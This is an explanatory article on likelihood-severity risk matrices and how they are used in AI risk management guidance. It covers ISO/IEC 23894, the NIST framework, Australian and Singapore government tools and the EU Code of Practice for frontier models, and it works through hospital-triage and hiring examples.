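# Likelihood-severity matrices in AI risk management guidance and frontier AI frameworks

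## What a likelihood-severity matrix is and what it does in risk management

A likelihood-severity matrix is a grid for rating risks. One axis lists categories of likelihood, from rare to near certain, and the other lists categories of severity, from trivial harm to catastrophe. An assessor picks one category (a "band") on each axis, finds the cell where the two meet and reads off a risk level such as "low", "high" or "4". The grid is also called a risk matrix, heat map or consequence/likelihood matrix. According to Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), which adopts the international standard IEC 31010 on risk assessment techniques unchanged, it is the most common way to report the size of a risk. IEC 31010 permits but does not require a matrix, which it lists in an annex with about forty other techniques.

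Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence now have to decide whether to rate its risks with a likelihood-severity matrix. The decision depends partly on what they mean by risk.

### Two definitions of risk

The two axes match a definition of risk from product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international safety standards, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity ..." (quoted in Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines it in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act's definition includes both probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them, so it does not by itself call for a matrix.

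ISO's general guideline *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good, bad or both, and the objectives can be financial, legal or anything else an organisation pursues. ISO offers the document as guidance and does not certify anyone against it.

The choice of definition matters when the people at risk are outside the organization. For a hospital that uses an AI model on its patients, risk in the Guide 51 sense covers injury to a patient. Risk in the ISO 31000 sense also covers a lawsuit, a missed waiting-time target and the chance that the model speeds up care. It includes injury to patients because their safety is one of the hospital's objectives. Touzet and colleagues prefer the Guide 51 sense for advanced AI because the harm can reach society at large. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,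 Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the steps of its process from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content, for much the same reason.

Vocabulary also varies. Some documents use "impact", "consequence" or "magnitude" for severity, which is how bad the harm would be. ISO deliberately uses "likelihood" more broadly than mathematical probability, to include subjective judgements and chances described only in words.

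### A matrix for a hospital triage model

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to sort patients by urgency as they arrive in the emergency department. The model might mark an urgent patient as routine, and the patient would get worse while waiting.

The hospital first needs bands for severity and likelihood. It can borrow the severity bands and the grid from NHS Digital and PRSB's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018), which assessed a standard for children's health records in England and did not involve AI. "Minor" means a small injury to one patient with quick recovery. "Considerable" includes a severe injury from which one patient should soon recover, "Major" includes the death or permanent incapacity of one patient, and "Catastrophic" means the same for several patients. The report defines its likelihood bands in words ("Low" is something that could occur but mostly will not), so the hospital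 in this example adds its own frequencies.

| Likelihood of the harm at this hospital | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high: more than once a year | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High: once in 1–10 years | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium: once in 10–100 years | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low: once in 100–1,000 years | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low: less than once in 1,000 years | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

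Each level has a rule. Level 1 needs no action. Level 2 is acceptable if reducing the risk further is impractical or would cost more than it is worth. Level 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. At level 4 the hospital must remove the hazard or add a safeguard, and level 5 is unacceptable.

Standards Malaysia recommends choosing the severity first and then estimating how likely that outcome is. The hospital chooses the death or permanent injury of one patient, which is Major, and estimates its likelihood from (imaginary) trial data. About 1,600 urgent patients arrive each year, and the model misses one in 200 of them, or eight a year. Staff spot most of these patients in time, and doctors estimate that one in 40 of the patients the model misses would die or suffer permanent injury. That is 0.2 patients a year, or one every five years, which counts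 as High likelihood. In the matrix, High likelihood and Major severity meet at level 4.

Rating the likelihood of the miss would be an easy mistake here. Misses happen eight times a year, which is Very high, so the same patient harm would then be placed at level 5.

Now suppose the hospital has a nurse re-examine, within fifteen minutes, every patient the model marks as routine, and the nurse catches nine in ten of the model's misses. The expected rate of serious harm falls to once in fifty years, which lowers the likelihood to Medium. The severity is still Major, so the risk moves to level 3. A second, equally effective check would cut the rate to once in 500 years, but the risk would stay at level 3 because Low likelihood and Major severity also give that level. The level therefore would not help the hospital decide whether the second check is practical.

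The real assessment went much the same way. Five people reviewed seven hazards in a three-hour online workshop, and five hazards initially scored above 2. After safeguards, three scored 3, including the treatment of a wrongly identified patient, which had started at 4. NHS Digital and PRSB accepted all three. For the wrong-patient hazard, they argued that the safeguards had made the harm as unlikely as the scale allowed and that nothing could make it less severe.

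Hospitals in England have a legal reason to assess the risks of AI products. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes two standards that require a risk assessment of digital technology, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for adopters. Both are under review, and NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* page gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for comments.

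### Words, numbers and scores

Scales can be qualitative, quantitative or semi-quantitative. A qualitative scale has only descriptions or an order, such as "remote" or "frequent". A quantitative scale has measured quantities, such as deaths per year. Semi-quantitative scales lie between the two, and Standards Malaysia uses the term for several arrangements: one axis in numbers and the other in words, bands with numerical limits, or numbers attached to verbal categories. The triage matrix is semi-quantitative because its severity bands are verbal and its likelihood bands have limits in years. Touzet and colleagues also classify the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of national emergencies, as semi-quantitative.

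Sources do not always use the labels "quantitative" and "semi-quantitative" in the same way. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year" as an example of a band that makes a scale quantitative, but under IEC 31010 a banded scale would be semi-quantitative. It is therefore safer to look at what the bands contain than at the label.

Numerical bands usually grow by a factor of ten at each step, so values within one band can differ by up to tenfold. If both axes use such bands, likelihood multiplied by severity can differ by up to a hundredfold between two risks in the same cell. MOD calls the matrix a coarse tool for this reason.

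Many organisations also turn the cell into a risk score. BSO (2026), from the shared-services body of Northern Ireland's health service, numbers the bands on each axis from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Scores of 1–3 are low, 4–6 moderate, 8–12 high and 15–25 extreme. RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from an NHS trust in northern England, uses the same numbers and grades, and both documents let trusts adapt the table. A triage risk with a 4 on each axis would score 16, "extreme", and a safeguard that lowered its likelihood to 3 would reduce the score to 12, "high". The levels in the NHS Digital grid were assigned to each cell directly, without multiplication.

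A shipping matrix that MOD reproduces from the International Maritime Organization adds the category numbers instead. There is a mathematical reason for this. If every band is ten times the one below it, the category numbers behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(frequency × severity) = log(frequency) + log(severity)

Multiplying the category numbers has no such justification, and Standards Malaysia advises against arithmetic on ranking scales in general.

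### Safeguards, registers and acceptance criteria

The triage risk was rated level 4 before the nurse's check and level 3 after it. Practitioners call the risk before protective measures inherent risk and the risk that remains afterwards residual risk. The distinction is not always clear. The starting estimate for the triage model already assumed that staff would notice most of the missed patients, which is itself a protective measure. NHS Digital and PRSB likewise took existing safeguards into account when they scored what they called initial risk. Standards Malaysia therefore recommends that assessors always state which safeguards they have assumed to work. Otherwise, two hospitals could both report an inherent risk of level 4 for quite different situations.

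The ratings normally go into a risk register, a list of identified risks with their causes, existing safeguards and planned measures. An entry for the triage model would describe how a missed case leads to harm, give the likelihood and severity levels, and record the nurse's check. It would also name a risk owner, whom ISO's draft vocabulary standard *Risk management* (2021) defines as someone with the accountability and authority to manage the risk. A register can describe likelihood in a sentence instead of using a matrix, though many registers include some kind of rating.

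Risk acceptance criteria are rules, set in advance, for which risks an organisation will tolerate. The rules attached to levels 1 to 5 are an example. A criterion can depend on more than a risk's position on the grid, since whether a level 3 risk is acceptable depends on whether anything practical remains to be done. Criteria can also exist without a grid. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit is a risk threshold because it specifies a harm and the highest tolerable likelihood of that harm.

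The grid and the risk criteria have to be designed to fit each other. If an organisation would tolerate its worst outcome at some very small likelihood, Standards Malaysia recommends making the lowest likelihood band small enough to represent that likelihood. Otherwise the grid rates every activity that could conceivably lead to that outcome as intolerable, regardless of any measures taken to reduce the risk. In the NHS Digital grid, a Catastrophic risk is always level 3 or higher, so accepting it always requires an argument that further reduction is impractical.

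### Where the matrix sits in the process

ISO 31000 sets out risk management as a sequence of steps. In *identification*, people find and describe what could go wrong, here a missed urgent patient. In *analysis*, they work out how it could happen and how large the risk is. In *evaluation*, they compare the result with the acceptance criteria, and in *treatment*, they change the risk, for instance by adding a nurse's check. They then repeat the steps to see what risk remains. ISO's vocabulary defines *risk assessment* as the first three steps.

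Sources disagree about where the matrix belongs. MOD places it in evaluation, after someone has estimated likelihood and severity by other means. Ziosi and colleagues discuss it under analysis, as a way to combine qualitative values, and IEC 31010 puts it under recording and reporting. The triage example suggests why each placement is reasonable. Finding the cell gives a level, which completes the analysis, and applying the rule for that level is evaluation. The matrix doesn't produce the estimate in either step, so a poor estimate leads to the wrong cell. The "once in five years" estimate came from a trial and from doctors' judgement, and MOD lists expert judgement, historical data and detailed modelling as the possible sources.

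### Ranking, accepting and communicating

People use the same grid for three jobs, and the jobs do not make equal demands on it.

**Ranking** risks is the least demanding use of a matrix. A hospital with sixty risks in its register needs only a rough order to decide which to examine first. Standards Malaysia describes this screening as common, particularly for deciding which risks to refer to senior management, and considers a matrix suitable when there is too little data or time for detailed analysis.

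**Deciding whether a risk is acceptable** is a more demanding use of a matrix, because a position on the grid must correspond to a real amount of harm. MOD guidance recommends matrices for comparing risks within one system but calls them ineffective for understanding absolute risk. It also warns against using one to check a numerical safety target or as the only technique for a complex or high-consequence issue. IEC 31010 is more permissive and allows a matrix to help decide acceptability. NHS Digital and PRSB went further in practice, using their levels to determine whether a hazard needed more safeguards.

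For **communicating** risks, a coloured grid lets a board member see in seconds which ones rate highest on both likelihood and severity, and MOD counts this ease among the matrix's advantages. But plotting a risk as a single point makes the estimate look more certain than it is, so MOD suggests error bars for uncertain estimates.

An organisation can reasonably trust a matrix for one of these jobs and not another. For example, evidence that a matrix ranks risks tolerably well would not show that its "acceptable" zone is safe.

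### Frontier AI frameworks and the positions in dispute

The hospital model does one task in one building, whereas frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models and could help people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI publish frontier AI frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting such severe risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that these frameworks mostly express acceptance criteria as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger particular safeguards. A similar rule for the hospital would require the nurse's check for any model able to sort patients unaided, whatever the estimated rate of deaths.

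One position in the resulting debate is to score AI risks on a matrix like any other risks. A matrix is quick to use, works with little data, and shows different kinds of harm on one page. A more cautious position is to score only some AI risks. IEC 31010 supports this caution. In it, Standards Malaysia calls a valid estimate of a risk's magnitude impossible when people can identify the source of the risk but can hardly specify the harm or its likelihood.

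Supporters of capability thresholds would base decisions on what a model can do, which developers can test before anyone has been hurt. Touzet and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, because it leaves out who would misuse the model and how well defences would hold. They argue for numerical risk models, which trace each step from a hazard to a harm and estimate likelihood and severity along the way, with the uncertainty stated. Regulators could then compare the results with risk thresholds set beforehand. Touzet and colleagues still accept verbal or semi-quantitative ratings for risks that are hard to quantify, so the disagreement is partly over which AI risks those are.

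## Scoring AI risks inside organisations: ISO/IEC 23894, the NIST framework and risk registers

Most organisations that have to manage AI risks buy AI systems rather than build frontier models. A bank, retailer or government department might buy one to shortlist job applicants or answer questions from the public. Many of these organisations already rate risks such as fire, fraud and late projects on a likelihood-severity matrix, so the obvious option is to add AI risks to it.

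### The case for a matrix

Organisations have practical reasons to use a matrix. It is quick to complete: the NHS team that assessed the children's health records standard needed five people and three hours. It also shows different kinds of risk together. A retailer considering a customer-service chatbot has to think about leaked personal data, wrong refund advice and a supplier going bankrupt, and few firms have a single unit for measuring all three. Standards Malaysia lists the ability to compare different types of harm among the matrix's strengths, along with ease of use, quick ranking and a clear display. MOD says one matrix can cover harm to people, environmental damage and financial loss, provided that assessors can express them all in common terms, such as money.

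A matrix also fits the risk management a company already has. Nexacu, an Australian vendor, based its *AI risk assessment template* on the international AI risk standard. It tells firms with company-wide risk management that they are extending an existing process rather than building a new one. The committee that oversees the company's other risks can read the AI entries alongside them, in the same colours.

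Finally, the ratings leave a record. If a chatbot leaks customer data two years after launch, an auditor can look up who rated that risk, what reasons they gave and who accepted it. Nexacu's template requires a named person for every risk the firm accepts.

The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) answers the matrix's critics by saying that it supports decisions rather than making them. He argues that most of its flaws appear only when people use it alone, which he thinks is rare. He would pair it with a well-defined statement of each risk, robust definitions of likelihood and severity, an order of preference among types of safeguard, and a cost-benefit estimate for each safeguard. This defence is reasonable, but it partly supports the critics, because the cost-benefit estimate is a separate calculation and a matrix alone does not show whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

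### What ISO/IEC 23894 asks for

The main international guidance on AI risk is ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023). It follows the clause structure of ISO 31000, the general risk management guideline, and adds advice where AI needs it. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in February 2024, according to BSI (2024), the British standards body. Reviewers of frontier AI have objected that such standards were written for narrow AI, though that matters less to an organisation such as a bank with one credit model.

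Deussen (2022), who edited the standard, presented its final draft in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*. He stressed that it is guidance only, with no requirements and no basis for certification. An organisation therefore can't fail the standard by scoring its risks badly or not scoring them.

Four clauses are relevant to scoring. Clause 6.3.4 covers risk criteria, which an organisation sets before it assesses any risks. In Deussen's outline, the organisation decides how to define and measure severity and likelihood, determine the level of risk, and account for combinations and sequences of risks. It also considers time-related factors and its own capacity for risk. It could determine the level of risk with a five-by-five grid, for example, or as an expected loss in dollars.

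Combinations of risks are easy to neglect. Suppose a company uses one language model for customer service, hiring and contract review. If the supplier changes the model, all three uses could go wrong in the same week, and a register with three separate entries would not show that they could fail together.

Clause 6.4.3.2 covers the assessment of consequences. The organisation considers how critical an impact is, includes both tangible and intangible effects, and applies criteria for the overall impact. By this stage it should have listed what is at stake for itself, for individuals and for society.

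Clause 6.4.3.3 covers likelihood, which is harder to estimate. ISO/IEC warns that historical information about AI can be limited and that expectations can change quickly. A firm that has used a chatbot for six months has little basis for choosing between "once in ten years" and "once in a hundred".

Clause 6.4.4 of ISO/IEC 23894 covers evaluating risks against the criteria set at the start. The standard calls for assessing likelihood and severity, and organisations may choose a matrix or another technique.

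Like ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 covers risk from the organisation's perspective. Deussen explained that effects on individuals, society and the environment are considered as part of managing risks to the organisation. A rejected job applicant's loss might therefore appear in the register mainly as a possible lawsuit. A newer standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), focuses more directly on the people affected. It covers benefits and harms to interested parties, system failures and foreseeable misuse, and includes an annex on using it with ISO/IEC 23894.

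### Building the grid: advice and warnings in IEC 31010

IEC 31010 gives instructions for organisations that choose a matrix, but it does not recommend using one. BSI notes that the standard does not guarantee that any technique will be effective in a given circumstance.

Standards Malaysia advises each organisation to write its own likelihood and severity scales. The sample scales in IEC 31010 have deliberate gaps so that nobody can copy them. The severity scale should run from the worst credible harm down to the smallest harm of interest, and both scales should normally rise in tenfold steps. The organisation should then test a draft to check that the resulting actions match its real attitude to risk.

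When an organisation runs several AI systems, the tolerable likelihood for one risk should allow for other risks that could lead to the same outcome. If a hospital group runs ten systems and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a death, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 1 in 100, assuming the failures are independent. This combined risk can be unacceptable to the group even if each entry in its risk register looks acceptable.

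Published templates do not always follow this advice. The *Risk Rating Matrix* (2026), a template for AI projects, uses "under 10%" as its lowest likelihood band, and its top severity band includes a privacy breach that exposes the personal data of millions. A 9% chance of such a breach therefore gets the same rating as a one-in-a-million chance, although it is 90,000 times as likely and few boards would treat the two alike.

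Standards Malaysia lists limitations of the matrix that better bands would not remove. Different people often give the same risk very different ratings, which leaves the matrix open to manipulation. The assessor has to choose one severity even when an event could cause anything from a nuisance to a disaster. There is also no way to determine how many low risks equal a medium one.

A rating also depends on how finely someone describes the risk. An assessor might rate "the model discriminates against applicants" as "possible". If the assessor splits it into discrimination by sex, age, ethnicity and disability, each entry is less likely than the whole and may fall into a lower likelihood band. The register could then show four lower-rated risks instead of one higher-rated risk, even though the applicants are no safer. Standards Malaysia recommends deciding how to group scenarios before rating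 them.

### The NIST framework: likelihood and magnitude without a grid

In the United States, the usual reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, an organisation identifies and documents the likelihood and magnitude (severity) of each impact it has found, including beneficial ones. The framework does not prescribe bands, a grid or a tolerable level of risk. One company could write "likely, moderate" and another "30% a year, about $2 million", and both entries would be consistent with the framework.

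NIST's crosswalk pairs the ISO/IEC 23894 clauses on consequences and likelihood with both the Map and Measure functions of its own framework, and pairs risk evaluation with Measure only. This makes sense if an organisation first estimates consequences and likelihood while describing the system, then revises the estimates once it has test results. The crosswalk describes the Manage function as prioritising risks and acting on them according to their projected impact. A company can use one risk register for both the ISO/IEC standard and the NIST framework.

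Two companies that follow the same guidance may produce ratings that nobody can compare, because each is free to define "major" differently. A government that wants comparable ratings from dozens of departments has to write the scales itself.

### Australia's five-by-five grid

An Australian government policy of December 2025 requires agencies to start assessing the impact of every AI use within its scope by 15 December 2026, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*. The scope includes uses that could cause more than insignificant harm, materially influence administrative decisions or draw on personal data. Agencies can choose whether to use the tool for these assessments, but those that do must complete its risk matrix.

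An assessing officer rates eight risks: reduced access to public services, unfair discrimination, stereotyping, harm to people or the environment, privacy, two kinds of security problem, and damage to public confidence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) describes five severity bands for each one. For discrimination and privacy they are, in brief:

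| Severity | Unfair discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Negligible instances, fixed before they cause harm | Data-handling errors that compromise nothing sensitive |
| Minor | Isolated cases affecting a small number of people | Exposure of limited sensitive data about a small group |
| Moderate | Noticeable harm to certain people or groups | Breach of a moderate amount of sensitive data, with some distress |
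| Major | Major, tangible harm to individuals and several groups | Serious misuse of sensitive data about a large part of the population |
| Severe | Systemic discrimination that severely harms a broad range of people | Exposure of a vast number of people's data, causing severe harm |

These bands have no numbers, and they combine the harm with the response to it. A privacy error is "insignificant" partly because staff correct it quickly, so the officer has to guess how fast the agency would react. For severe discrimination, the full description includes public outrage and possible legal action. Outrage is a poor measure of harm to people whom the public rarely hears from. The guidance partly addresses this problem by telling officers to consider the perspectives of marginalised groups, including First Nations people.

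The officer then combines severity with likelihood. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, from the earlier version of the policy, gives the full grid. Its five likelihood bands run from rare through unlikely, possible and likely to almost certain. The table below shows which likelihoods produce each rating:

| Severity of the harm | Rated Low if | Rated Medium if | Rated High if |
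|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | possible or less likely | likely or almost certain | never |
| Minor | unlikely or rare | possible or more likely | never |
| Moderate | rare | anywhere from unlikely to likely | almost certain |
| Major | never | rare or unlikely | possible or more likely |
| Severe | never | rare | unlikely or more likely |

The officer looks up a verbal rating instead of multiplying scores. Only six of the 25 combinations are Low, and none of them involves a Major or Severe harm. Eleven are Medium, a rating that covers risks as different as systemic discrimination that would be rare and negligible discrimination that is almost certain.

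That fault is less serious here because the rating mainly determines whether a project needs a full assessment, not how much discrimination to tolerate. If all eight risks are Low, the approving officer can endorse the project and end the assessment. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome*, if any risk is Medium or High, the agency can complete the full assessment, change the project until every rating is Low, or drop it. A High rating also brings in a governance body. Both discrimination cases go on to the full assessment, where someone has to examine them properly.

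Two more rules make the gate stricter. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* tells officers to choose the higher rating when they are unsure or disagree, and to use the highest of the eight ratings as the overall one. One High rating therefore makes the overall rating High, even if the other seven are Low. Because the eight categories are fixed, an officer also can't easily split discrimination into four entries with lower ratings.

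The stage at which officers account for safeguards also changed. The pilot version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment* had officers rate each risk after taking account of safeguards, including ones that were only planned. A team could have promised a safeguard, rated the risk Low because of it and skipped the full assessment. The 2025 guidance has officers rate inherent risk first, assuming only baseline safeguards, and residual risk at the end. The Digital Transformation Agency tested the pilot with 21 volunteer agencies in late 2024 and used their feedback to revise the tool.

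### Other governments, other rules

Australia's states and territories combine ratings in other ways. The Australian Capital Territory's draft *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template* records both the highest rating and the number of risks rated medium or above. Eight medium risks therefore look worse than one, but not under the federal rule. Western Australia's government uses residual risk. A project goes to the state's AI Advisory Board if any risk is still mid-range or higher after safeguards, if the project costs more than $5 million, or if it has money from a particular digital fund.

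New South Wales has moved away from asking officials to rate AI risks themselves. Its Office for AI said a new framework replaces "lengthy, subjective self-assessments", according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. Officials fill in a spreadsheet that calculates the risk category, which the office expects to cut the time from days to under half an hour. There are 16 questions, and the answers also generate the mandatory actions, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*. A public chatbot that collects sensitive personal information is automatically high-risk, regardless of how likely its operators think a leak is.

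This leaves much less room for wishful rating, but the result still depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the questions and decided what each answer should trigger. If they got a category wrong, every agency will repeat the mistake.

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) uses a much smaller grid to help organisations decide how closely people should oversee an AI system. Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from 2020, describes three levels of oversight. With a human "in the loop", a person makes the decision with the AI's help. With a human "over the loop", a person monitors the system and can take control. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts alone. The grid rates the probability and severity of harm as high or low, and organisations define harm for themselves. The grid is optional, and PDPC does not assign a level of oversight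 to each of its four cells.

PDPC's worked example is an online shop that recommends food products. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides what to buy, so PDPC recommends a human-out-of-the-loop approach. The recommendation would be the same whether the probability of harm was high or low.

Companies in the framework's case studies used the two axes alongside other considerations. Grab, a ride-hailing firm that makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, left people out of the loop because a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone and no human could keep up. Suade Labs, which sells software for financial regulation, put a human in the loop, citing the cost of breaking the rules and the expertise needed to read the results. It did not mention how likely an error was. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering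 model and chose a human-over-the-loop approach.

PDPC says that factors other than probability and severity also matter, such as whether the harm is physical, whether it can be reversed and whether human involvement is feasible. Singapore has since added a separate framework for AI agents, which can act on their own. Its first step is to assess the risks and limit the agents' powers, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026).

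### A register entry from start to finish

A company's risk register uses the same elements. For example, a retailer might want an AI model to shortlist applicants for jobs in its shops. The figures in this example are invented, but the retailer uses the Australian severity bands and grid.

The retailer first runs the model on last year's applications, from 1,000 men and 800 women with similar qualifications. The model shortlists 200 of the men (20%) and 96 of the women (12%). The retailer then applies the "four-fifths rule" from US employment practice, which PDPC describes in another of its case studies. Under this rule, the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. Here the ratio is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. The gap arises because the model ranks people with career breaks lower, and more of those people are women. At the men's rate, 160 women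 would have been shortlisted, so 64 lost their chance of an interview.

The retailer writes the risk as "women are shortlisted at less than four-fifths of the men's rate in a hiring round, and lose interviews as a result". Without changes, this is almost certain to happen again. For severity, the team hesitates between Moderate (noticeable harm to certain groups) and Major (major, tangible harm to individuals and several groups). It follows the Australian rule and chooses the higher rating. A likelihood of Almost certain and a severity of Major give an inherent rating of High.

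The retailer then retrains the model without the career-break data and tests it on twenty past hiring rounds. The gap reappears in two of them, or 10%. The retailer also has an analyst compare the selection rates before any rejections go out. The team expects the analyst to miss the problem or skip the check one time in five, so the chance that a round harms applicants falls to about 2%, which the retailer rates as Rare because it is under 5%.

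| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Women are shortlisted at less than four-fifths of the men's rate and lose interviews |
| Cause | The model learned from past hiring to mark down career breaks |
| Existing safeguards | Recruiters read the shortlisted applications only |
| Inherent rating | Almost certain, Major: High |
| New safeguards | Retrained model; analyst compares selection rates before rejections go out |
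| Residual rating | Rare, Major: Medium |
| Risk owner | Head of recruitment |
| Accepted by | Human resources director |
| Next review | After each hiring round, or when the model changes |

If the retailer had chosen Moderate instead of Major, the inherent rating would still have been High, but the residual rating would have been Low. Under a rule like Western Australia's, which is based on residual risk, that choice could determine whether a board sees the project. The retailer should record why it chose Major, since the test data do not settle the choice.

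Standards Malaysia advises moving each new safeguard into the list of existing ones once it is working. Next year's inherent rating will then include the effect of the analyst's check, so the risk will start at Medium. Someone who reads only the latest version of the entry may not realise that the risk could return to High if the analyst left.

Some problems do not suit a register, because registers usually describe events. For example, recruiters might slowly stop questioning the model's choices over several years. That change would not happen on a particular day, and it is hard to give it a likelihood per hiring round.

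### Can a violation of rights be scored?

Discrimination raises a more basic objection, which is that a matrix lets low likelihood make up for high severity. This may be acceptable for a late delivery, but an applicant has a right not to be rejected because of her sex. A 2% chance of violating that right does not make the violation small, and on this view the retailer may not accept the risk on her behalf in exchange for faster hiring. The trade can look odd in the *Risk Rating Matrix*, which puts AI that perpetuates discrimination in the same top severity band as a project delay of more than six months.

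One reply is that nobody can avoid considering likelihood. Human recruiters discriminate too, and any way of choosing between applicants has some chance of treating one of them unfairly, so an employer that refused to take that chance could not hire. The employer has to know which violations are most likely to decide where to look first, and a matrix can help with that without implying that any violation is acceptable.

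Another reply is to keep the limits outside the grid. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies not to treat its tool as authorising an AI use, so a Low rating does not make an unlawful project lawful. An organisation can also adopt a rule that ignores likelihood. A toolkit from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) offers departments several levels of appetite for legal risk. At the "averse" level, a department rejects any AI project that might face a legal challenge, even one very unlikely to succeed. But this limit is optional. At the "open" level, a department may accept the exposure if it takes steps to reduce it and the gain outweighs the impact, which is the trade-off at issue in the objection. The toolkit also counts legal challenges to the department, which can miss violations because people who do not know that an algorithm rejected them rarely sue.

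These replies work better for some cells of the Australian grid than for others. A Major or Severe harm never rates Low, however unlikely it is, so it always leads to a full assessment. A Moderate harm rates Low if it is rare, so the assessment of an AI use that would noticeably harm a particular group, but probably won't, can end at the first stage. The agency would then not have to answer the tool's questions about human rights in general, which are in the full assessment.

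The severity bands may be a bigger problem than likelihood. The Australian scale for discrimination rises largely with the number of people affected, and it rates isolated cases involving a few people as Minor. If a model wrongly cut off one disabled person's income because of her disability, the case would fit that description, although the harm to her could be ruinous. The NHS grid, by contrast, rates the death of a single patient as Major. A public agency could write its discrimination bands the same way, so that a grave wrong to one person starts near the top of the scale.

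## Scoring in frontier AI frameworks: the EU Code of Practice and developers' own scales

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The main guide to that duty is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025.

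Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers can show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. But providers that sign it commit, among other things, to estimating the likelihood and severity of harm.

### An estimate in almost any format

Measure 3.4 of the Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. These risks always include large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The estimate can take the form of a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or any other adequate format, and it can use words, numbers or both.

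The Code gives three example formats. To compare them, suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance in a given year that its model will enable a cyberattack costing €300 million.

| Format | Example in the Code | The imaginary cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" | "moderate" |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" | unlikely, high |
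| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage" | 1–10%, €100 million–€1 billion |

A regulator can use the last row to calculate an expected loss of €1 million to €100 million a year. The range is wide, but the regulator can check it against other figures. The second row at least separates likelihood from severity. The first row shows neither, since "moderate" could equally describe a small harm that happens every week.

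Signatories estimate probability and severity at the end of a long analysis, and may report the result in one word. They gather outside information, for example from incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. They also test the model, write scenarios of how harm could happen and build risk models from those scenarios. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the findings from tests and modelling feed into the estimate. Signatories must also take account of serious incidents and use methods that are at least state of the art.

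The Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks where the data are too poor for a complete assessment, but Measure 3.4 makes no exception for those risks. A provider with almost no evidence about loss of control, for example, still has to give a probability, even if it only writes "unlikely".

Each provider decides who makes the estimate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their owners, and giving assurance. Separating these roles should mean that the manager who wants to launch a model is not the only person who checks its rating.

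### Capabilities set the tiers

Unlike the Australian government's grid, the Code does not require a risk rating to determine what happens to a project next. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk based on the model's capabilities. They may also use its propensities (what it tends to do), risk estimates or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Signatories describe the safeguards they would need for each tier. They also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far.

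METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that shows how a developer could put this into practice. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, wrote it for a hypothetical company and does not present it as an ideal. The template has several pages on tiers and their safeguards but one sentence on the format of risk estimates, which allows scores, matrices and distributions.

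A model reaches METR's cyberattack tier when it can solve at least half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. The company's risk matrix doesn't affect whether a model reaches the tier. A model that solves 40% of the challenges is below it even if the matrix rates a major attack "likely", and a new version that solves 55% needs the safeguards even if the matrix hasn't changed.

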